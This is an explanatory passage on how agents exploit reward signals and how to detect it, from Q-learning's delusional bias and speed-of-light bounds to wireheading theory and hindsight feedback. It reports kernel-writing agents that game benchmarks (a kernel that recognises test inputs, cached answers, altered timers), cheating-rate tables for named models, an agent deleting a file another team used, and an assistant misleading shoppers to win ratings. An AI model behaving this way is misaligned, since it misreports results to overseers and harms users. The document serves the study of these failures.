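An agent can also make impossible payoff claims without a world model. Q-learning, one of the most widely used forms of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, the agent moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

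where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The update assumes that the agent will be able to take the best action in every later state. In 2018 Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, showed that this assumption can fail when a neural network or a simpler formula computes the estimates. The same adjustable numbers determine the agent's choices in many states, so some combinations of choices are impossible. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

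The example amounts to four rooms in a row. In each room, the agent can continue or leave. Continuing from room 4 gives a reward of 2. Leaving room 1 gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10 per cent chance of taking the agent to room 4. Leaving any other room ends the game with no reward. Rewards are not discounted, so the best plan is to continue in every room and collect 2.

The formula that computes the estimates cannot represent this plan. For the two middle rooms it depends on a single adjustable number w:

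| Room | Estimate for continuing | Estimate for leaving | The agent continues if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8w | 0 | w is positive |
| 3 | −w | 0 | w is negative |

The agent can learn to continue from room 2 or from room 3, but not from both. Yet the update for room 2 uses the value of continuing from room 3. When that value is high, the update increases w, which raises the estimate for room 2 but lowers the estimate for room 3 that the update relied on.

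The best policy the agent can represent is to leave room 1 and continue if it lands in room 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning with frequent random exploration instead settles on leaving both rooms, which is worth 0.3. More data would not correct the error, because it is not due to noise. A larger network can represent more combinations of choices, but any network of fixed size excludes some.

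Schipper's coherence test would not catch this error, because it checks only whether some action could produce the consequence in each state, and continuing is available in both rooms. The conflict appears only when the agent checks whether one policy can make both choices.

Lu and colleagues fix this by storing each value with the conditions that justify it. Continuing from room 2 is worth 2 only if w is positive in room 2 and negative in room 3. No number meets both conditions, so the algorithm discards that value and keeps achievable alternatives. They prove that this finds the best policy the agent can represent. But the algorithm needs a table entry for every state and action, which rules out most practical problems.

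*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the strict check with a penalty. The agent stores the action assumed in each earlier update. If the current network gives another action in that state a higher value, the penalty grows with the difference between its value estimates for the two actions. For instance, if the assumed action was to continue, and the network now values continuing at 1 and leaving at 1.4, it is penalized for the difference of 0.4. The full method also trains several networks based on different assumed actions, so that one bad early assumption does not ruin the result. It improved Q-learning in a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a large margin, and the penalty alone also helped.

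### Making the model and the values agree

An agent with both a world model and value estimates can check them against each other. The value of a state should equal the reward the model predicts for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reduce any mismatch between the two.

Agreement alone proves little, however. A model that predicts no reward anywhere is perfectly consistent with values of zero. So is a model that promises $1 million at every step, if the agent discounts later rewards by 10 per cent per step and values every state at $10 million:

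$1 million + 0.9 × $10 million = $10 million

Farquhar and colleagues therefore combined the consistency training with ordinary training on real experience, which would soon contradict the predicted reward of a million dollars a step.

The results also depended on whether training adjusted the values or the model. In small random environments, the most successful version treated the model's predicted reward plus the later value as a fixed target and moved the earlier value towards it. This learned faster than updating the values alone. The reverse version did harm by keeping the earlier value fixed and changing the predicted rewards and next states to match it. A plausible reason is that the agent's values are mostly wrong early in training, so this version teaches the model to predict rewards that fit those wrong values.

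## Reward scores that exceed physical limits

An agent can calculate some limits instead of learning them from experience. For example, chip makers publish how many operations a chip can perform each second and how fast it can move data, and the agent can use these figures to calculate a program's shortest possible running time. A report of a shorter time is a feasibility failure, unless the calculation relies on a wrong assumption.

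Such reports are common among AI systems that write kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip and does one step of an AI model's work, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so developers let AI agents write thousands of them and reward the agents for speed. The usual reward is the speedup over PyTorch, a standard software library for AI models:

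speedup = PyTorch's time / new kernel's time

This reward approaches infinity as the measured time approaches zero, and the easiest way to get a time near zero is to skip the work. The result is reward hacking, as defined in the previous section.

### The speed-of-light bound

Engineers call the shortest possible time the speed-of-light bound, though it has nothing to do with light. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems, works out the bound for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip:

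1. Each of the N² entries in the result takes N multiplications and about N additions. That makes 2N³ operations, or about 137 billion.
2. The H100 performs at most 990 trillion of these operations a second, so the computing takes at least 0.138 ms.
3. The kernel must also read two matrices from memory and write one. At two bytes per number, that is about 96 MB. The memory moves at most 3.35 TB a second, so the transfer takes at least 0.029 ms.
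4. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so the bound is the larger of the two figures, 0.138 ms.

As a formula:

T_min = max(operations / peak computing rate, bytes / peak memory rate)

If a kernel's reported time for this task is 0.1 ms, something is wrong. The estimated minimum time assumes that every computing unit is always busy and that the kernel starts instantly. Real kernels take longer, so Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends a closer look even at a kernel that exactly matches the minimum.

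The bound also limits the speedup. If PyTorch takes 0.2 ms for this multiplication, a kernel that performs the same operations can be at most 1.45 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup is possible only when PyTorch takes at least a hundred times the minimum time.

### Speedups of 150, 374 and 1,000

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that wrote kernels, and reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside programmers soon tested the kernels and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch. Within days Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

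Stanford Scaling Intelligence describes a cheat of this type. A kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads a correct answer that was already in memory. Comparing the result with the speed-of-light bound could have raised suspicion before the announcement, because a 150-fold speedup is possible only if PyTorch was running at less than 0.7 per cent of the speed the chip allows.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models write kernels for the KernelBench problems, with five attempts at each. The largest speedup, 374x, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The test inputs were all positive. GPT-5.5's kernel recognised the test by the size of its input and returned the input unchanged.

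The 374-fold speedup is too large to come from a real calculation. The input holds 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers, and reading them and writing them back moves 12.9 GB. The H200 chip in the experiment can move 4.8 TB a second, so this takes at least 2.7 ms. For that to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take a full second, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence timed it at about 7 ms on the slower H100.

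In this case the timer worked and the answers were correct for the inputs supplied, but the claim that the kernel had computed ReLU was false. Zhang and colleagues exposed this by also testing each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. With the signs reversed, the kernel returned negative numbers that it should have replaced with zero.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) reported speedups of more than 1,000 times in early attempts at a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. The timing test repeated the same inputs, which let the agent's kernel save its first answer and return it on later runs. After the researchers banned such tricks, the agents reached a speedup of about 93 times. On the longest inputs, the final kernel's matrix multiplications ran at roughly half of the chip's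 peak rate, so they could run at most about twice as fast on that chip.

But a huge ratio alone does not prove cheating. The same researchers report a speedup of 1,101 that they consider genuine. The kernel picks the 2,048 most relevant items from a list. When the list has no more than 2,048 items, it skips the scoring and returns them all. The ratio is large because the slow PyTorch version scores every item anyway. The kernel took 0.004 ms in a typical case of this kind. Even reading all the data for the scores would take only about 0.0005 ms, so the reported time is well within physical limits.

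### Rejected submissions

Researchers at Nvidia built the bound into the reward itself. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, collected 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculated a speed-of-light bound for each one on Nvidia's B200 chip. If T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the time of an already optimised baseline and T_SOL the bound, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

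Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Unlike the speedup, this reward has a maximum, but only for feasible times. A reported time of 10 microseconds would score 5, and the score would grow without limit as the time approached zero. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the bound as a reason to review both the kernel and the bound.

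The evaluation system rejected 589 (14.5 per cent) of the roughly 4,000 submissions from the AI agents.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did its work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved correct answers and returned them later | 67 | 1.6% |
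| Used other methods | 29 | 0.7% |

Checks during execution and an AI reviewer that read the code caught these submissions. The bound could have caught some of them too, since altered timers and saved answers can produce times near zero. But an agent that controls the timer can instead report a believable time.

Organisers of live competitions combine similar defences. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe three contests in which people and AI agents submitted kernels for AMD chips, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. After they added a system of fixed rules, conservative physical limits and an AI judge, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 per cent of 141,800 to 0.37 per cent of 40,998. The comparison is before and after, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the physical limits, or how many cheats became harder to detect.

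### How often current models cheat

The 14.5 per cent in SOL-ExecBench comes from one optimisation system and one type of task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published broader tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines four of its figures with four that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported from the same tests.

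| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The true rates may be higher if some cheating goes undetected. For this reason, UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, which uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, treats the rates it measures as lower bounds.

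Even the lowest rate in the table matters when an agent makes many attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being a cheat, a hundred attempts have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. In a search for fast kernels, a cheating attempt may well have the shortest reported time and be kept. Checking the winner is therefore more useful than the low average rate suggests.

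Most of Gray Swan's scenarios probably have no physical limit to check a reward score against. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This did free the space, and no calculation about the disk would have revealed the problem.

### Cheats that stay within the limit

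Lower-precision arithmetic, the most common cheat in SOL-ExecBench, is hard to catch with a speed limit because the chip really is faster at lower precision. The H100's ordinary 32-bit units perform about 67 trillion operations a second, so multiplying the two example matrices on them takes at least 2 ms. A kernel that rounds the numbers to 16 bits could finish in 0.2 ms, which is ten times faster than the 32-bit minimum but still slower than the 16-bit bound of 0.138 ms.

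A stricter bound of 2 ms would catch this kernel, but it would also reject legitimate ones. Many programmers routinely use TF32, an intermediate mode on recent Nvidia chips that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision. Lin and colleagues also allow lower precision on some problems if the inputs and outputs have the same format and the answers stay within tight tolerances. Whether rounding counts as cheating depends on what the user needs, and that can't be determined from the chip's specifications.

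TF32 also inflated speedups that were nowhere near a physical limit. The standard KernelBench test ran PyTorch without TF32, so a kernel could look fast just by turning it on. Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch as well and excluded kernels that failed their extra inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that chain several operations together, the fairer comparison alone cut the speedup from a physically plausible 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs cut it slightly further, to 0.85.

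On small problems, even a kernel that does nothing can pass a check against the physical lower bound on runtime, because starting any kernel takes a few microseconds and the bound may be shorter than that. Stanford Scaling Intelligence found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran in microseconds and enlarged them until each took between 1 and 15 ms. They did this mainly to get meaningful timings, but it also makes the bound more useful.

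Errors in the specifications have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues give the H200's 16-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, four times the figure that Stanford Scaling Intelligence use for the H100, although both chips have the same computing units. Nvidia lists the larger number for 8-bit arithmetic on matrices in which half the entries are zero. Using that number lowers the bound on computing time for the example matrices to 0.035 ms, so a false report of 0.05 ms would pass.

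### Honest results below the limit

A bound can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues found and removed three KernelBench problems whose correct answer is always zero. In one of them, the last steps replace every positive number with zero and then limit the results to between 0 and 1, which leaves only zero. A kernel that returns zeros immediately is correct for every input and has a measured speedup of 30 to 200, but a bound that counts all the operations in the problem would rule it out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own bounds, which depend on the size of the inputs but not their values, and so miss savings from repeated or structured data.

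The memory part of the bound assumes that data come from the chip's main memory, but the H100 has a much faster 50 MB cache. Three 16-bit matrices with 2,048 rows and columns take only 25 MB, so when a test repeats the same multiplication, they may all be in the cache, and the measured speed may legitimately exceed the memory limit. Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run.

They also lock the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz. Luo and colleagues recorded the chip running at 1,940 MHz for some of their kernels. A minimum computing time calculated for 1,500 MHz would be 29 per cent too long for a chip running at 1,940 MHz.

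The matrix example assumes the standard method of multiplying matrices, which takes 2N³ operations, but other methods need fewer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so a kernel can split each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix into four blocks and save about an eighth of the operations. This lowers the minimum computing time from 0.138 to about 0.121 ms. A legitimate kernel using this method that took 0.13 ms would fail the check.

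On an H100, such a kernel is unlikely at this size. Strassen's method saves 0.017 ms of multiplication but needs 18 block additions, which take about 0.135 ms in total if each one reads its blocks from main memory and writes the result back. The time saved grows with N³ and the time for the additions grows with N², so by this estimate the two are equal at about 32,000 rows. Kernels that combine the additions with other steps could reach that point with smaller matrices. For very large matrices, a bound based on 2N³ could therefore reject real progress.

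Applying Strassen's trick to blocks within blocks reduces the number of operations to roughly N^2.81. Mathematicians spent decades lowering the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For N = 4,096, N^2.25 is 134 million, about a thousandth of the 137 billion operations in the standard count. A kernel can't necessarily be a thousand times faster, because the exponent describes only how the work grows with N. The actual number of operations also depends on a constant factor, which can be enormous for the fastest known methods.

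The proof gives no minimum for matrices of one particular size, so it cannot replace the figure of 0.138 ms. The memory limit is safer, because every method has to read both matrices and write the result, which takes at least 0.029 ms if the matrices start in main memory. A reported time of 0.1 ms for the example could come from cheating or from a better method, but no kernel can do the multiplication in 0.02 ms under that condition.

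## Reported rewards against predicted outcomes

Few tasks have a physical limit like the one on a chip's speed, but an agent can still doubt an excellent reward if its world model predicts that nothing good has happened. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In the robot's world model, the house is still as dirty as before.

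What the robot does next depends on which of two sums it maximises:

Σ P(reading | action) × reading against Σ P(state | action) × U(state)

If the robot maximises its reward reading, it stays in the shower. If it maximises U over the outcomes it predicts, and U measures how clean the house is, it gets out and cleans. A feasibility check would not help, because the robot correctly predicts that staying in the shower will give it a maximum reading. This is a valuation failure, because a reading of 1 is valuable only if clean floors cause it, and here water does.

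### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* generalised this temptation with the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box with a function d. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). The paper considers four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

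| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal | Sets the signal to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Sends itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Sends itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, since the box hides the part it has yet to learn about |

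For the reward-seeking agent, they also worked out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let p be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent can earn honestly if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box pays the full reward of 1 at every step. The agent therefore uses the box once

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

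An agent that can honestly earn 0.5 per step will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure, and one that can honestly earn 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Exploration can raise p close to 1, so a better world model makes this agent more likely to cheat.

Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one that cares only about survival. It can get the maximum reward at every step, so the only remaining danger is that something changes its code.

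Language models that grade their own answers may have a simple kind of delusion box. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that such models could gain control of their own reward signals. This behaviour is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

### Utility computed from the agent's model

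Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states in that model:

U(history) = Σ P(state | history, model) × U(state)

The agent's observations enter this formula only as evidence about the state. Falsifying them makes the evidence worse without improving the state.

In one example, an agent watches a switch through a sensor that it can overwrite using a "delusion box". The switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random position. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it has an even chance on every guess and averages 0.5, so it avoids the delusion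 box.

The example depends on the agent needing new information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model has no further use for observations. Using the box then neither helps nor harms it.

A harder problem is that designers have to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works only if the agent can find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard writes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

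### Reward as evidence about utility

Designers could avoid writing down the utility function if the agent learned it from rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent two sets of beliefs for this purpose. B contains its predictions of which state an action leads to and what reward reading it will see there. C contains its probabilities for different candidate utility functions. These imply a probability for each reward that an honest evaluator would give in state s:

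C(r | s) = the total probability of the candidates u with u(s) = r

An agent that treats reward as evidence can still have an incentive to tamper with it. Suppose a chess program is two-thirds sure that its evaluator wants it to win and one-third sure that the evaluator wants it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 in either case, or lose the game, which is worth −1 if the evaluator wants a win and +1 if the evaluator wants a loss. If it loses and fixes its sensor at 1, it will take the reading as proof that the evaluator wanted it to lose. The program expects to believe this, so it values the rigged loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

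Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. An action a is consistency-preserving if

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0

For every state the action might lead to, the probability the agent gives each reward reading must equal the probability it would give that reward from an honest evaluator, based on the agent's present beliefs about utility.

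The rigged loss fails this test because the agent is certain that the reading will be 1 but assigns a probability of only one third to an honest reward of 1. An honest loss passes and is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

For permitted actions, they prove that the agent's value formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and candidate utility functions. The reward reading has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. It can still learn from the reading it actually gets. They compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

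Some broken sensors still pass the test. In the neutral position, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 is consistent there. The paper also lists this sensor, and one that reverses the reward's sign, as consistent after a loss, but neither meets the paper's own definition of consistency. After a loss, a working sensor would never report 0, and reversing the sign turns a two-thirds chance of −1 into a two-thirds chance of +1. The paper's error doesn't affect the theorem.

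Another test of the method used a toy world with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. A reward-maximising agent always chose a setting that reported the highest reward. The consistency-preserving agent inferred its beliefs about utility from two states with accurate sensors. With most parameter values, it could then take only actions that left the sensor accurate.

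The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and nobody yet knew how well it would hold if B and C matched only approximately. It also assumes that sensors fail only when the agent deliberately tampers with them, but the robot in the shower may not have meant to tamper with its sensors.

### When each state reports only on itself

Everitt and colleagues later dropped the assumption that corruption is deliberate. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function may change that reward before the agent sees it. An ordinary learning agent sees the reward for a state only while in that state.

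If any pattern of corruption is possible, the agent cannot learn which readings are true. For any world where the true reward of each state is R(s), there is a mirror world where it is 1 − R(s) and the corruption cancels the difference, so the agent sees the same readings in both. Whatever the agent does, its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The robot may suspect the readings it gets in the shower, but the readings it gets for baking cakes could equally be false.

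Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, if n states might be corrupt, the agent's long-run loss can be 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 with ten such states. This holds both for agents that maximise the reported reward and for agents that use it only as evidence of the true reward. An agent of the second kind settles in the state it believes is best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it sees there will correct that belief.

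An agent can reduce its risk of choosing a corrupt state by picking at random among states with high readings instead of always picking the highest. If two of 50 such states are corrupt, a random pick has a 4 per cent chance of being corrupt, while an agent that always picks the highest reading may choose a corrupt state every time.

### Reports from other states

The agent can do much better if it can learn about a state from other states. Suppose a robot has three rooms to choose from and knows that its sensors are faulty in at most one of them. In each room it receives a report on all three.

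| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shower's report on itself is false. If it were true, the reports from both the kitchen and the hall would be wrong, but at most one room is faulty. If each room reported only on itself, the robot would see 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the shower. Any one of these reports could be false, or none, which leaves four possibilities.

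Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from

- at least one state that it knows to be uncorrupted, or
- more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can be corrupt.

In the second case, the true reports always outnumber the false ones. If one room is faulty, three reports are enough, but two could contradict each other, leaving the robot unable to tell which is true.

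Such reports might come from stories, from watching what a supervisor chooses to do, or from occasional careful evaluations by people. The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives the report, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a short-circuited sensor. But a supervisor who thinks every tidy-looking room is clean will give the same false report wherever the agent receives it, so a majority vote will confirm the error.

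A world model can give the robot a similar outside view. While it is still dry, the robot can predict that a shower will leave the floors dirty. This prediction is useful only if the robot judges the predicted outcome by the state of the floors rather than by the reading it expects from the sensor.

### Why reward models overrate unfamiliar answers

The same problem occurs when the reward comes from a reward model, which developers train on answers that people have compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from one range of answers, but a language model trained against its scores starts to produce different ones. High accuracy on the original range doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new answers, and training reinforces the overrated ones, much as a planner favors the options that its world model overestimates.

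A model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of medical questions. A more trustworthy "gold" score rose to 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

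A common defence is pessimism, or lowering a reward model's score when that score is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to choosing among several answers from a language model, subtracting a larger penalty from the scores of less typical answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead relies on disagreement between several reward models, as some planners do with their world models, and lists rules for combining the scores, such as using only the lowest.

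Distance from the training data is not a reliable guide to this uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), more conservative training made a language model's answers more similar to the reward model's training data, yet the reward models' scores for them differed more, possibly because the answers had also become less varied. A penalty for unfamiliarity would therefore have been smallest where the scores were least certain. Pessimism also does not account for an answer's consequences, so it may penalise an excellent new answer and leave a familiar kind of flattery unpenalised.

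### Scores given before and after the outcome

People who rate an answer right after reading it are predicting how useful it will be, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may give the assistant top marks and discover the truth only when the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the value expected at this point the foresight value and distinguish it from the hindsight value:

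Foresight value = expected utility under the customer's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected utility under a world model that the conversation has not influenced

An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the customer, but it can raise the hindsight value only by helping the customer make a better purchase.

A test of the difference used language models that advised simulated customers. Each customer could buy one of three products, whose features they could not see, or buy nothing. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when a $1,000 television would have been suitable got a utility of 0.8.

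A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. It compared them immediately for ordinary training, but for hindsight training it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Each version used 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

On a scale from −1 to 1, an assistant trained on immediate feedback reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 while true utility fell to −0.71, meaning its customers would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

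The researchers then recruited 200 people to use assistants of both kinds. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement and could return it.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

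People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, so the difference in the other rows doesn't appear in the first. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters. But whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need a more elaborate method.

### Reward models that predict consequences

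Since then, other researchers have made predicted consequences part of the reward itself. In Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, the agents write machine-learning programs. Running each program takes time on a real machine, so a language model predicts the result instead, and the agent trains on the predicted score. The researchers divide the error in that score into two parts:

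predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Averaging over repeated predictions reduces noise but not bias. Their bound on how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible one includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and training cannot remove this term.

The method therefore runs about 10 per cent of the groups of attempts for real. If programs with a predicted score of 0.9 average 0.6 when run, it replaces 0.9 with 0.6. It also gives the real results more weight when the simulator gets worse. At the end of a warm-up phase, each real group counts twice as much as a simulated one. If the simulator's squared error then triples, each real group counts four times as much, and the real groups' share of the total weight rises from 18 to 31 per cent.

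Training was consistently three to four times as fast as with real execution, and the agents did at least as well. However, the correction can only stretch or compress the scale of predicted scores, not reverse their order. If the simulator scores a broken program higher than a working one, the correction can at best make the two scores equal.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that only needs to choose between programs should not simulate them. A simulator that sees the task and the code adds no new evidence about what will happen when the code runs. The paper proves that choosing based on the simulator's predictions can never beat the best direct choice from the same information.

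Simulation can even make the choice worse, because a model that learns to predict a whole log may neglect the one line that matters. In their example, program 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and program 2 only 30 per cent. Each log also contains ten irrelevant entries, which are positive 10 per cent of the time for program 1 and 90 per cent for program 2. A crude simulator that fits a single rate to all eleven entries gets

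Program 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16

Program 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85

and always picks the worse program.

The model ForeCritic learned from 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. It outputs only the probability that each program will score higher than the other. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. When both programs were new to it, the figure was 71.5 per cent. In three research agents, it cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5 without lowering average scores by more than 0.01.

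These numbers are better evidence for learning from real outcomes than for skipping the simulation. ForeCritic had trained on results from the same 26 tasks, and before that training it was right only 54.5 per cent of the time. The theorem isn't evidence against simulated hindsight either, because it compares methods that use the same information, whereas a shopper who sees a simulated outcome learns something that the conversation may have hidden.

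Someone can also check predicted consequences. ForeCritic's output is a single probability, so an agent that doubts it has nothing else to examine. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a language model that predicts which services a software change will affect and the results of the automatic checks. During training, a program scores these predictions against what happened when the change ran, without using a learned reward model.

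*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses one model to predict what the agent will observe after each of four possible actions, and a separate model to estimate the chance of completing the task from there. If an action scores too highly, a developer can find out which model was wrong. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety, judging a response by its likely physical or social consequences instead of its wording.

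### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that they rely on a simulator instead of a reward score. The simulator can also be wrong, and an agent that trains against it can learn to exploit its errors, as planners do with their own world models.

Ordinary errors add up over the stages of a simulation. Lee and colleagues show that if the simulator's error at each of H stages is at most ε, the error in the expected score can reach Hε, plus any error in judging the result. With 20 stages and an error of 0.01 at each, the error can reach 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator is then sure to identify the better of two programs only if their true expected scores differ by more than 0.4.

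Liang and colleagues reply that a simulator need not be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote. They can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

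This defence isn't available when the simulator has to simulate the agent's own output. To predict how a program will perform, a simulator has to read it, and a comment claiming 99 per cent accuracy might influence the simulator's prediction. Training would then reward the agent for writing such comments.

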